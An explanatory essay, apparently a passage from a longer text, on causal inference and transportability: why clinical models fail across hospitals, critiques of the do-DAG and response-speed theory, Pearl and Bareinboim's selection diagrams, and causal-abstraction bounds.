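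Inputs outside the earlier range are the hardest to handle from data alone. Suppose researchers fitted Y := 3X + U to doses between 0 and 5. The equation gives an answer for a dose of 20, but other curves that match it up to 5 can give different answers. Reweighting the old cases cannot help because none are near 20. Software can instead decline to answer. Mesinovic and colleagues describe a screening system for diabetic eye disease that rejected patients' images as ungradable in community clinics, where the lighting and procedures differed from those used to develop it. This is safer than guessing, but a system that rejects many images is of little use to a clinic.

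### Why clinical models fail at new hospitals

Medicine has the longest record of such failures. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) reports that the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which Homer Warner built in 1961, did poorly on outside data. The paper divides the causes of such failures into those that a modeller can control and those inherent in how hospitals produce data.

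The controllable causes of failed transfer are overfitting, leaks of information that would not be available in real use, mismatched definitions, and applying a model to the wrong question. A leak occurs, for example, if the training data for a sepsis model include the antibiotics that doctors gave because they had already recognised sepsis. The inherent causes are differences in local practice and in how common a disease's causes are. Hospitals vary in which tests they order, when, and on what equipment, and a powerful model can learn to base its predictions on which machine took an X-ray or whether a blood test happened at a weekend.

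Lasko and colleagues suspect that the inherent causes explain many failures but know of no experiment that has measured what share. Overfitting and leaks can ruin a model's performance at a new hospital even if the two hospitals are alike, so a failure is not in itself evidence that a mechanism changed.

Their example of asking the wrong question is a 1997 model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia. Its developers hoped to use it to decide who could safely go home. A 2015 evaluation found that the model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. The prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care. Sending someone home is an intervention that removes that care, and the model had no information about the effect of removing it. Using the model to decide who could go home would have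 been dangerous even at the hospitals that supplied its data.

### Antipsychotic drug trials

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia to predict remission after four weeks in 1,513 patients. The predictions were based on 217 variables, including symptoms, medical history, blood tests and the assigned treatment. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of remissions and non-remissions that a model predicts correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

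| Patients used for testing | Average balanced accuracy | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients used for training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| One trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The fall from 0.72 to 0.60 happened within single trials, so it reflects overfitting. Only the further fall to 0.54 could come from differences between trials. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have differed too much (one trial enrolled teenagers and another older adults), that the trials may not have collected the right data, or that outcomes may depend on features shared by all patients in a trial. Such features would act like the hospital-wide effect modifier above.

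Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, offer the simpler explanation that the models had too many useless inputs. They pooled 18 trials and split the patients at random, so that differences between trials could not explain a poor result. With 33 inputs, the same type of model averaged 0.58. Adding 184 columns of random noise reduced this to 0.54, the figure Chekroud and colleagues had found. A combination of five models trained on 4,384 patients reached 0.63, and 0.68 on three further trials not used in training.

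This shows that useless inputs are enough to produce the failure, though trial differences may have contributed. Hieronymus and colleagues also caution that their models may rely on something trivial, such as some patients starting close to the threshold for remission. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* tested models of remission in two groups, 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. Models trained on either group scored between 63.5% and 65.7% on the other, close to their results in the group they were trained on.

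The models in all three studies are predictive. Chekroud and colleagues scored predictions of who would recover. Because the five trials assigned treatment at random, their data could also support a causal estimate of how much the drugs help different patients, but the prediction scores don't measure that. A drug can have the same effect in every trial even if nobody can predict which patients will be well in four weeks.

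### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018. It was developed with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

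The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the developer's figure. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient who develops the condition higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is chance. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alarms were correct. Some of the gap came from measurement. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered imprecise. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists validations elsewhere with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

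Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust with its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all made this adjustment.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
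| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that led to sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the thresholds do not transfer between sites. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

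The differences in AUC are harder to interpret. Wong and colleagues note that the model did better where more patients already had sepsis on arrival, which is easier to predict than sepsis that begins in hospital. A model can therefore score differently at two sites because one has harder cases, even if the relation between inputs and sepsis is the same at both. The study also cannot show how well an unadjusted model would transfer, because every site had adjusted it.

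Other sepsis models have transferred well. Sepsis Watch, introduced by Duke University Hospital, performed strongly in a different health system, a result that *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* calls uncommon. The test covered 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*.

The sepsis models are also predictive. They estimate who will develop sepsis under a hospital's usual care, much as the slope of 3.5 predicts recovery under site A's usual prescribing. Models that learn local practice would be expected to fail in this way. None of these studies tested causal models, so the failures are little evidence against them, but they also don't show that a causal model would have done better. A causal model built from the same records would have to account for the same billing codes, testing habits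 and unrecorded severity.

### Removing what varies or modelling it

Butler and colleagues often recommend leaving out whatever is likely to change. For the dementia model, they would drop the donepezil prescription and keep the biomarker. They also discuss a skin cancer classifier that learns to associate cancer with the marks dermatologists draw around suspicious moles. Since marking habits vary, they propose editing the marks out of the training images, or training on images from several hospitals with different habits. They add that an unstable input may still be worth keeping if the shift is mild, though it is hard to know beforehand whether it will be.

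Lasko and colleagues doubt that removal will work for hospital records in general, because local practice influences nearly everything in them and little would remain. They propose using two models instead. A process model, trained separately for each site, infers the patient's underlying condition from the local records, and a disease model, shared by all sites, makes predictions from that condition. Adjusting a single model at each site, as Epic's customers do, is simpler, and Lasko and colleagues accept that it can work well. They argue for two models on the grounds that the split yields medical knowledge that hospitals can share.

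The best evidence for the split comes from eye scans. A system that decided which patients to refer to a specialist had an error rate of 5.5% on its original type of scanner and 46% on another type. Its first stage mapped the layers of tissue in the scan, and its second stage used the map to make the decision. When the developers retrained only the first stage on scans from the new type of scanner, the error rate fell to 3%.

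They could do this because they knew tissue layers were the right intermediate variables and could label them by hand. Hospital records have no comparable labels, so the process model would itself have to do causal representation learning. Lasko and colleagues knew of no full implementation of their proposal.

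## When individuals respond at different speeds

Two individuals can share a causal graph, and even the same eventual effect, but reach that effect at different speeds. Li and colleagues see this as a main reason causal models fail to transfer. In their example, a drug is expected to take 30 days to have its full effect, but it takes 20 days in a young patient and 50 in an older one. A study that measures everyone on day 30 records 150% of the expected effect in the young patient and 60% in the older one.

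The 150% is 30 divided by 20, which assumes that the effect keeps growing after it is complete. Elsewhere in the paper, the young patient's figure is 100%, which makes more sense for a drug with a "full" effect. The two patients average 105% with the first figure and 80% with the second, so the day-30 study's estimate is either about right or a fifth too low.

Li and colleagues accept that averaging over patients does little harm when a study estimates one effect, but they worry that small errors can "snowball" in large graphs, where each equation's output feeds into the next. They also object to attributing the difference between the two patients to a hidden confounder. Strictly, speed of response is an effect modifier, and it is a confounder only if it also influences who takes the drug.

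### The do-DAG and its timelines

A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without loops. Li and colleagues propose a version they call the do-DAG, in which an arrow stands for an effect however long the effect takes. A node's value describes the individual's status, not a measurement on a particular date. Each effect unfolds along a timeline, which is a series of equal time steps, and different effects can have different timelines. Stretching an arrow makes its effect slower, and a person's own do-DAG is the general one with some arrows stretched or shortened. Where two causes A and B influence the same node, their effects add up:

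v = f₁(a) + f₂(b)

This rules out causes that modify each other's effects, as when rain produces more runoff from wet soil than from dry soil.

The paper's main example has two timelines. A patient's LDL cholesterol and blood pressure influence the risk of type 2 diabetes over weeks, months or years on the first timeline. Doctors prescribe a statin if LDL is high, and the statin lowers LDL on the second timeline, which has 30-day steps. Lower LDL then reduces the risk of diabetes. The example assumes this last link, but randomised trials have found that statins slightly raise the risk. An ordinary model would predict the risk at the next time step from the current values of LDL, blood pressure and statin use. This fixes how long each causal effect takes relative to the others.

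Li and colleagues call the resulting error causal representation bias. It requires three conditions:

- confounding, as when LDL influences both the prescription and the later risk of diabetes
- effects that run along more than one timeline
- individuals whose relative speeds differ between timelines

A patient who responds half as fast as another along every causal arrow does not meet the third condition, because the ratios between the arrows' speeds are the same in both patients.

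Invented numbers show why the ratio matters. Suppose LDL rises by 0.2 units a day as a disease progresses, while a statin lowers it by 30 units over 30 days and then keeps it there. The change in LDL after t days is

L(t) = 0.2pt − 30 × min(dt/30, 1)

where p is the speed of the disease and d the speed of the drug, both equal to 1 for a reference patient.

| Patient | Change by day 30 | Change by day 60 | Largest fall |
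|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (p = 1, d = 1) | 6 − 30 = −24 | 12 − 30 = −18 | 24, on day 30 |
| Everything at half speed (p = ½, d = ½) | 3 − 15 = −12 | 6 − 30 = −24 | 24, on day 60 |
| Only the drug at half speed (p = 1, d = ½) | 6 − 15 = −9 | 12 − 30 = −18 | 18, on day 60 |

The patient who is slow in everything goes through the same changes as the reference patient, only later. If a modeller measures her on day 60 instead of day 30, the reference model fits her exactly. Changing the measurement date doesn't work for the patient who is slow only in responding to the drug. On day 30 the drug has had half its effect, and by the time it has had its full effect, his disease has advanced twice as far as the reference patient's had on day 30, so his LDL never falls by 24 units.

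However, a uniform slowdown is harmless only if the modeller knows about it. A model that predicts a fall of 24 units on day 30 for every patient is wrong by 12 units for the uniformly slow patient and by 15 for the other patient.

### Can ordinary causal models represent different speeds?

The formula for L(t) is already an ordinary structural causal model with two extra numbers per patient, the speeds p and d. These can be among the background variables, or noise terms, that *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) includes in each equation.

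Individual response speeds are harder to estimate than to write down. Leaving the disease aside, suppose the drug has lowered a patient's LDL by 6 units on day 10. The patient may be on course for a fall of 30 units over 50 days, or 12 units over 20 days. A second measurement on day 30 would distinguish the two cases, because LDL would have fallen by 18 units in the first and 12 in the second. For a patient who has not yet taken the drug, a modeller would have to guess the speed from characteristics such as age. The do-DAG does not remove this difficulty.

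Li and colleagues also point out that statin use and LDL influence each other, which creates a loop in an ordinary graph. The usual solution is a separate node for each variable at each point in time, as in *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (2024). January's LDL influences January's prescription, which influences February's LDL, so the graph no longer has a loop. An intervention can then replace the equation for one variable at one point in time. To represent a slow drug, a modeller can add arrows from earlier months or a variable that counts the days since the first dose.

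One can also treat a variable's whole course over time as a single value. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues, 2016) does this for systems of differential equations. In its example, springs connect two masses, and an intervention forces the first mass to swing back and forth in a set rhythm but leaves the equation for the second unchanged. However, the construction describes only long-run behavior and treats two courses as equivalent if they eventually converge, so it would not distinguish a patient who reaches an effect after 20 days from one who reaches the same effect after 50.

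*Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* (Boeken and Mooij, 2026) models the full course of a process, including the early part. A stochastic differential equation describes how a quantity changes from moment to moment under random disturbance. Boeken and Mooij work through a circuit of genes in the bacterium *E. coli*, in which each gene's protein suppresses the next gene. To represent knocking out one gene, they fix its messenger RNA at zero for the whole period, and the model then gives the later course of every protein. They prove that the do-calculus, Pearl's rules for deriving the effects of interventions, holds for a broad class of such systems, even with feedback loops.

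Boeken and Mooij's work partly supports Li and colleagues' concern. They warn that observing a continuous process only at fixed times can invalidate estimates of causal effects and produce a misleading graph. Suppose a statin affects diabetes risk only through LDL. Two patients may have the same LDL on day 30, although one patient's fell in the first week and the other's fell the day before. Their later risks could differ, so the day-30 reading does not capture everything the statin has done through LDL. An analyst who had only that reading might wrongly add a direct arrow from the statin to diabetes.

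*Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2024) splits a process at chosen times and notes that the definition extends easily to different times for each variable. A modeller could therefore record LDL every month and diabetes every year without needing a new kind of graph. But all three mathematical frameworks need somebody to supply or estimate the equations, and none shows that individual speeds are easy to learn from sparse medical records.

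Time warping is a more practical tool. *Variable-lag Granger Causality and Transfer Entropy for Time Series Analysis* (2020) uses it when the delay between a cause and its effect varies. The algorithm stretches and compresses one series to match another as closely as possible, which gives a separate lag for each moment. It then tests whether the realigned series helps to predict the other. The same technique could align a slow patient's data with a fast patient's. A single warp would be enough if all the variables slowed down equally, but if the causal arrows' speeds changed relative to one another, each arrow would need its own warp.

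Warping works best when cause and effect have similar shapes, and is less suited to linking a short burst of rain to the slow rise of a river fed by groundwater. Granger causality also tests only for prediction, so if a hidden variable affects X quickly and Y slowly, X can help to predict Y without influencing it.

### The redefinition of do() and the theorems

Li and colleagues take do(A) to mean that a change in A happens, and they define its effect without reference to a date. On their account, a study that measures the outcome after exactly 30 days measures a correlation. Pearl's do(x) only sets X to a value and does not involve timing. LDL on day 30 and LDL on day 50 are separate outcomes, and the drug has a causal effect on each.

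If the older patient's LDL would have stayed constant without the drug, then the drug caused all of the change seen by day 30, even though this is only 60% of the change it will eventually cause. Li and colleagues draw a useful distinction between the effect so far and the final effect, but both are causal.

Their first theorem is that a valid structural model must be compatible with a Markov decision process, a reinforcement learning model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. They give no proof, and the requirement is too strong. Boeken and Mooij prove the do-calculus for a class of systems that includes some in which earlier states also affect the next one directly. A modeller can also often restore the Markov property by adding variables to the state, such as the patient's speeds and the days since the first dose.

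According to two corollaries in the paper, ordinary models are valid if all effects share one timeline, or if there are several timelines but no confounding. The opening example casts doubt on the first corollary, since it involves one drug and one timeline, yet a single day-30 figure is wrong for both patients. The second has a similar problem. If doctors assigned the statin at random, nothing would confound its effect, but the patient who responds slowly would still show a fall of 9 units on day 30 instead of 24.

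Randomisation does provide the correct average effect for the patients in the study. By day 30 the drug alone has lowered LDL by 30 units in a fast responder and 15 in a slow one. The average effect is therefore 22.5 units at a hospital where half the patients respond slowly, and 30 at a hospital where none do. Different speeds block transfer here in the same way as any other unmeasured effect modifier, even without confounding or a second timeline.

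### How the method works

Li and colleagues' method has four parts. The first is an autoencoder for each variable. An autoencoder is a neural network that encodes its input as a list of numbers, called a latent vector, and then reconstructs the input from that list. Most autoencoders compress their input, but these ones expand it, since each of the ten watershed variables has only one to five columns of data. The program repeats columns at random until there are 12, and adds 12 more to indicate the month. A special layer then combines the resulting 24 columns in pairs to make 576 numbers, using a formula of the form

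y = x₂ × exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

Here s and t are simple functions of x₁, so anyone who knows x₁ can recover x₂ exactly. The encoder reduces the 576 numbers to a 16-dimensional latent vector.

In the second part, each arrow has a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward. The network predicts the effect's latent vector from the cause's. Training alternates between reconstructing the cause from its own vector, the effect from the cause, and the effect from its own vector.

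Li and colleagues then "stack" the arrows. For instance, after learning that rain affects soil water, the program adjusts the vector for soil water so that it can also help predict runoff, while still matching the soil water data. The program can join arrows this way until they form the whole graph.

The last part searches for arrows using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The program compares the latent distribution it predicts from a variable's causes with the one it obtains from the variable itself. Li and colleagues interpret a low divergence as a strong causal effect. Starting from the weather variables, the program repeatedly adds the arrow that increases the total divergence least.

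None of these parts contains a number for an individual's speed or a separate time axis for each effect. The networks might learn something equivalent, but the design doesn't require them to, so the software corresponds only loosely to the do-DAG.

Their second theorem, on the size of the latent vector, is also doubtful. It requires at least as many dimensions as the rank of the data matrix, which is the number of linearly independent columns. The argument relies on a result about principal components that applies to linear autoencoders, but a nonlinear autoencoder can need far fewer dimensions. For example, the three columns t, t² and t³ have rank 3, but the single number t determines all of them. The watershed data have 32 columns, and Li and colleagues chose 16 dimensions after finding 64 redundant, but they do not report the rank.

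### The watershed test

The experiment used the simulated Root River data. The next table gives the root mean square error for each variable that has causes in the graph, as a percentage of the variable's standard deviation. The first error column is for reconstructing a variable from its own latent vector, and the second is for predicting it from all its causes.

| Variable | Error from its own vector | Error from its causes | KL divergence |
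|---|---|---|---|
| Evapotranspiration | 4% | 17% | 7.6 |
| Snowpack | 7% | 25% | 9.7 |
| Soil water | 6% | 78% | 39.8 |
| Aquifer (groundwater store) | 36% | 50% | 53.7 |
| Surface runoff | 4% | 16% | 8.1 |
| Lateral flow (through the soil) | 4% | 35% | 21.9 |
| Baseflow (from groundwater) | 6% | 19% | 49.0 |
| Streamflow | 4% | 5% | 5.5 |

The autoencoders reconstructed everything well except the aquifer. Li and colleagues suggest that hydrologists' models of aquifers are still immature, so the simulated aquifer is close to random noise. A failure in training seems more likely, because the aquifer has only four columns of data, and a vector of 16 numbers should have ample room to store four numbers even if they are random.

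Predictions from causes varied much more in accuracy. They were most accurate for streamflow, unsurprisingly, since it combines surface runoff, lateral flow and baseflow, and least accurate for soil water. KL divergence ranks the variables differently. By that measure, baseflow appears much harder to predict than lateral flow, although its error was smaller. Each variable has its own learned vector, so a divergence of 49 for one variable and 22 for another may not be comparable, but the search for causal arrows relies on such comparisons.

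The search nevertheless recovered all 16 arrows of SWAT's graph. It found the arrows of the fast surface route first, then most of those for soil water and lateral flow, and finally those for groundwater. This matches the order of importance hydrologists expect.

For comparison, Li and colleagues ran fast greedy equivalence search (FGES), a standard program that adds and removes arrows to improve a statistical score. They specified which variables could not cause which others. Averaged over ten runs, FGES missed up to 30% of the possible links for a true arrow, and it did worst on the arrow from soil water to the aquifer. It also linked seven pairs of variables that have no arrow between them in SWAT.

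FGES clearly did worse, but the comparison is imperfect because FGES looked for links between single columns of data, while the new method looked for arrows between whole variables. The paper's account of the new method also has problems. The printed algorithm adds only one arrow for each variable that has causes, which would make eight arrows, not 16. The main text gives a divergence of 37.07 for the arrow from weather to soil water, but a table in the appendix gives 65.93. The main text and appendix also differ on which of soil water's two causes the program found first.

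Even a perfect result would not have tested the theory about speeds, because all the data come from one watershed. There are no individuals whose speeds could differ, and Li and colleagues say that ordinary models are valid in that case. They had hoped to calibrate a model from a well-measured watershed to a poorly measured one, but they did not test transfer between watersheds and left the comparison to future work, citing lack of space.

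For evidence of the bias in patient records, they cite Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), *Incorporating Causal Effects into Deep Learning Predictions on EHR Data*. That study used the records of 73,045 primary care patients at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. The researchers matched patients who started an additional drug with similar patients who had not, and treated the difference in later test results as the drug's effect. They then trained neural networks with and without these estimates. Training a recurrent network to predict the estimates first raised its AUC for predicting diabetes from 0.785 to 0.807. Simply adding the estimates to the inputs lowered the AUC to 0.702.

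The improvement suggests that ordinary training had missed some useful information about treatment. It is not evidence about individual speeds, because most of the time windows were two years long, too long to distinguish a drug that takes 20 days to work from one that takes 50. The preliminary training could also use the test patients' records (without their outcomes), an advantage the networks without the estimates lacked. All the patients came from one clinic, so the experiment did not test transfer either.

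Li's follow-up work recasts the theory as "relation-first" modelling and uses the same simulated watershed. Li again does not test the theory on a second watershed and leaves clinical records for later. Li also concedes that general-purpose simulators tend to run on a single timeline, and so cannot show the interactions that the theory is about.

SWAT may be more useful for this than the follow-up suggests, because it has separate settings for surface runoff and groundwater delays. Researchers could simulate one watershed with both delays doubled and another with only the groundwater delay doubled, then apply a model from the original watershed to each. If Li and colleagues are right, rescaling time should make the model work in the first case but not in the second. The do-DAG method would then have to outperform a simple model with one adjustable delay per arrow, and ideally also the streamflow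 models that hydrologists train on many basins.

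## Deciding whether a causal effect can be carried to a new population

A randomised trial in one city measures how well a therapy works there. A health service elsewhere may have only ordinary patient records, or only a census, and still need to know what the therapy would do for its own population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call an effect transportable if one can compute it for the new population from the trial, both populations' records, and a causal graph that marks where the populations may differ. They look for assumptions that would justify carrying a result over, whereas earlier writing mostly listed threats to doing so.

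### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

A selection diagram is the causal graph that the two populations share, plus a square "selection node" pointing into every variable whose mechanism might differ between them, in either its function or the distribution of its noise. A selection node allows for a difference without requiring one. If a variable has no selection node, the diagram assumes that its mechanism is identical in both populations. If every variable had one, we could learn nothing about the new population from the trial.

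In the simplest case, age affects both who takes the therapy and who recovers, and the therapy also affects recovery. The new region has an older population than the trial city, so a selection node points to age. No selection node points to recovery, which means that people of the same age respond in the same way in both places.

Let P describe the trial city and P* the new region, with x for the therapy, y for recovery, a for age and s* for being in the new region. Then

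P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)

= Σₐ P(y | do(x), a, s*) P(a | do(x), s*)

= Σₐ P(y | do(x), a) P(a | s*)

= Σₐ P(y | do(x), a) P*(a)

The second line splits the population by age. The third relies on two features of the diagram. First, the regions differ in recovery only because their ages differ, so s* adds no information once age is known. Second, the therapy does not change anyone's age, so do(x) can be removed from the last term. The resulting transport formula combines the age-specific results from the trial with the age distribution of the new region.

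If the therapy raises the chance of recovery by 0.30 in the young and 0.10 in the old, and 70% of the trial city but only 30% of the new region is young, the average effects are

trial city: 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.24

new region: 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.16

Applying the trial's figure to the new region would overstate the benefit by half. The correction needs no medical data from that region, since a census provides the ages.

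Demographers have reweighted figures by age for about a century, and the earlier comparison of Covid-19 deaths in China and Italy used the same method. The theory adds a way to tell when reweighting is the right correction.

### When a different correction is needed

Pearl and Bareinboim also consider a case in which nobody recorded age, but both places recorded language skills, which tend to improve with age and have no effect on recovery. With invented numbers, 20% of the young and 80% of the old in the trial city pass a language test, so 38% pass overall. In the new region, 62% pass. There are at least two possible reasons, and they imply different effects:

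| Why more people pass in the new region | True effect there | Trial's figure | Trial's figure reweighted by test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages are the same, but 54% of the young pass | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Only 30% of people are young | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Reweighting by test result is wrong in both cases. In the first, the selection node points to the test, which doesn't affect recovery, so the trial's figure applies unchanged. In the second, it points to age, so the analyst would need to find out people's ages. The pass rate is the same in both cases, so the analyst can't use it to decide which correction, if any, to make.

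A selection node on the treatment can be ignored. Such a node would represent the two hospitals' opposite prescribing habits, and a trial that assigns the drug at random removes the influence of those habits.

Variables that the treatment changes need a different formula. Suppose the therapy works partly by lowering a marker of inflammation, m, and the populations differ only in how the marker responds. If no hidden variable influences the marker together with either the treatment or recovery, then

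P*(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(y | do(x), m) P*(m | x)

For example, the marker might fall in 80% of treated patients in the trial. If 70% of those patients and 40% of the rest recover, the overall recovery rate with the therapy is 64%. If the new region's records show the marker falling in only half of treated patients, the formula gives a recovery rate of 55% there.

### A selection node on the outcome

Now suppose that recovery may work differently in the new region, so a selection node points to recovery. This node also covers differences in unmeasured effect modifiers, such as the quality of nursing, because they are part of the noise term for recovery.

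The trial's age-specific effects no longer apply, but it may still be possible to estimate the treatment's effect in the new region. If age is the only variable that influences both treatment and recovery, an analyst can compare treated and untreated people of the same age in the region's own records. Pearl and Bareinboim call such an effect "trivially transportable" because estimating it doesn't require the trial.

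No formula exists if a hidden variable also influences both treatment and recovery. To see why, consider only young people, half of whom are physically fit, although nobody records fitness. In both places, doctors give the therapy to 90% of the fit and 10% of the unfit. The new region's records show that 75% of treated and 35% of untreated people recover. Two quite different models fit these records:

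| Model of the new region | Fit people who recover | Unfit people who recover | Effect of the therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the therapy matters | 75% with it, 35% without | 75% with it, 35% without | 0.40 |
| Only fitness matters | 80% | 30% | 0 |

In the second model, nine in ten treated people are fit, so 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of them recover, and the same calculation gives 35% for the untreated. Because of the selection node, neither model restricts how recovery works in the trial city, so both are compatible with the same trial results. A formula that used only the trial and the records would give the same number for both models, but the true effects are 0.40 and 0.

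### Completeness, several sources and bounds

For more complicated diagrams, the general test is whether the do-calculus can rewrite P(y | do(x), s) so that s appears only in terms without do. The new population's records supply the terms with s, and the trial supplies those with do. Bareinboim and Pearl proved in 2012 that this test is complete for average causal effects, meaning that if no sequence of steps succeeds, no formula exists. As Pearl notes, they also found a graphical procedure that produces the formula whenever one exists. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives an algorithm with the same guarantee.

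Researchers can run the test before collecting any data and use the formula to decide what to measure. For example, in one of Pearl and Bareinboim's larger diagrams, two of the variables do not need to be measured. However, a negative answer is a worst-case result, because the theory allows any variable to modify the effect of any other. Further assumptions, such as that effects are additive, can make the effect transportable.

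Several trials can together give an estimate of an effect in a new population when no single trial can. Suppose one city differs from the new region only in how patients recover, and another differs only in how the inflammation marker responds to the therapy. The first city's trial shows how often the marker falls under the therapy, and the second city's trial shows how often patients recover with and without that fall. Combining these results gives the recovery rate under the therapy in the new region, even if the region has no treatment records.

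*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) compares this to a jigsaw puzzle in which each population supplies some of the pieces. When a piece is missing, one can still bound its value. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls an effect partially transportable if the data confine it to an interval narrower than 0 to 1 that holds in every model compatible with the diagram. Its algorithm splits a query into factors and returns formulas for the bounds.

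The simplest bounds date from around 1990. In the fitness example, half of the young people took the therapy, and 37.5% of all young people took it and recovered. If everyone had taken it, the recovery rate would be between 37.5%, if none of the other half recovered, and 87.5%, if all of them did. The same reasoning gives 17.5% to 67.5% if no one had taken it. The effect therefore lies between −0.30 and 0.70, so the therapy could help or harm.

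### One map between two models

*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) addresses two situations in which the classical theory gives no numerical estimate. Either the effect is not transportable, or nobody has collected data in the new population, so even a valid formula has no inputs.

One approach is to look for a single map that turns the source model into the target model, instead of checking each causal effect separately. The idea comes from causal abstraction, the study of how a detailed causal model relates to a coarser one, though here both models have the same variables and graph. The map may change only the parts of the model that contain selection nodes, and it must convert the source's distribution under every intervention of interest into the target's. If such a map exists, all the causal effects of those interventions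 carry over.

An exact map is a lot to ask for. Suppose a therapy raises recovery from 40% to 60% in the source and from 30% to 70% in the target, with no hidden confounding in either. The map can act only on recovery. It keeps a share k of recoveries as recoveries and turns a share r of failures into recoveries, so

0.6k + 0.4r = 0.7

0.4k + 0.6r = 0.3

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives k − r = 2, which is impossible because k and r are both shares between 0 and 1. So no such map exists, even though one could find the effect directly from the target's records. Felekis and colleagues call this the compatibility gap.

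Their theorem for models with hidden confounding also excludes interventions on only some of the variables that a hidden confounder connects. It therefore doesn't cover setting the therapy alone when a hidden variable influences both therapy and recovery, which is the standard non-transportable case. The approximate version is the useful part of their work for that case.

### How the intervals work

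The approximate method, TraCA (Transportation via Causal Abstractions), requires a linear model with additive noise:

X = WX + U

Here X is the list of variables, W contains the direct effects and U is the noise. Solving for X gives X = (I − W)⁻¹U, where (I − W)⁻¹ contains the total effects along all paths. The user specifies which mechanisms may shift and sets a radius that limits how far their coefficients and noise can move from the source's. The algorithm then alternates between improving the map and finding the target within that radius on which the map does worst. It needs no data from the target.

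The result is an interval around the value the map predicts. Its half-width is the sum of three quantities: the size of the map's correction, the most that the permitted changes in coefficients could move the answer, and the most that the permitted changes in noise could move it. Felekis and colleagues calculate a general interval, which works for many kinds of query, and a narrower "directional" interval for averages.

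The guarantee holds only if the true target lies within the radius. It also treats the source model as correct, so the interval doesn't account for errors in estimating that model. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) is part of another line of work, which Felekis and colleagues describe as seeking bounds over all models compatible with the graph and the data. This approach needs no radius but must solve each query separately.

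### Tests on simulated data

The simulation of a non-transportable effect has two variables, X and Y, related by Y = βX + U, and a hidden confounder. The coefficient β is 1.0 in the source and 1.5 in the target, so the average of Y under do(X = 1) rises from 1.3 to 1.8. The researchers chose a radius of 0.2 by checking how closely the transformed source data matched the target's observational data. With no information about the direction of the change, the directional interval ended at 1.72, below the true value of 1.8. When they set the algorithm to assume that β rises by 0.5, exactly the true change, the interval contained the true value but was 3.2 wide.

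That interval is much wider than necessary. The assumptions allow β to be between 1.3 and 1.7 and the average noise between 0.1 and 0.5, so the answer must lie between 1.4 and 2.2, a width of 0.8. The method gives a wider interval because it counts the map's correction as a possible error.

Ordinary regression can recover the exact effect in the target. In the source, experiments give an effect of 1.0 and regression on the observational data gives 1.6, so confounding adds 0.6. The same regression in the target gives 2.1, and subtracting 0.6 leaves 1.5. This works because confounding is equally strong in both populations, which the method's set-up also assumes. The effect is transportable under these linear assumptions, though not in general.

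Two other simulations used no target data. The researchers drew 100 targets at random from the permitted range of shifts and checked whether the intervals contained the true values.

| Simulation | Directional interval, radius equal to the shift (0.5) | Directional interval, radius too small (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Three variables (a treatment, an outcome and a common cause) | Contains the true values; 2.9 times narrower than the general interval | Contains 61% of true values for one query and 89% for the other |
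| Six variables, modelling lung cancer | Contains all true values; the general interval is too wide to be useful | Contains 30% of true values |

The lung cancer figures are for the version of the algorithm that describes the noise by its mean and covariance instead of by individual samples. The theorem guarantees full coverage at a radius of 0.5 because the targets came from the range it assumes. The width of the intervals and how quickly they fail when the radius is too small are more informative.

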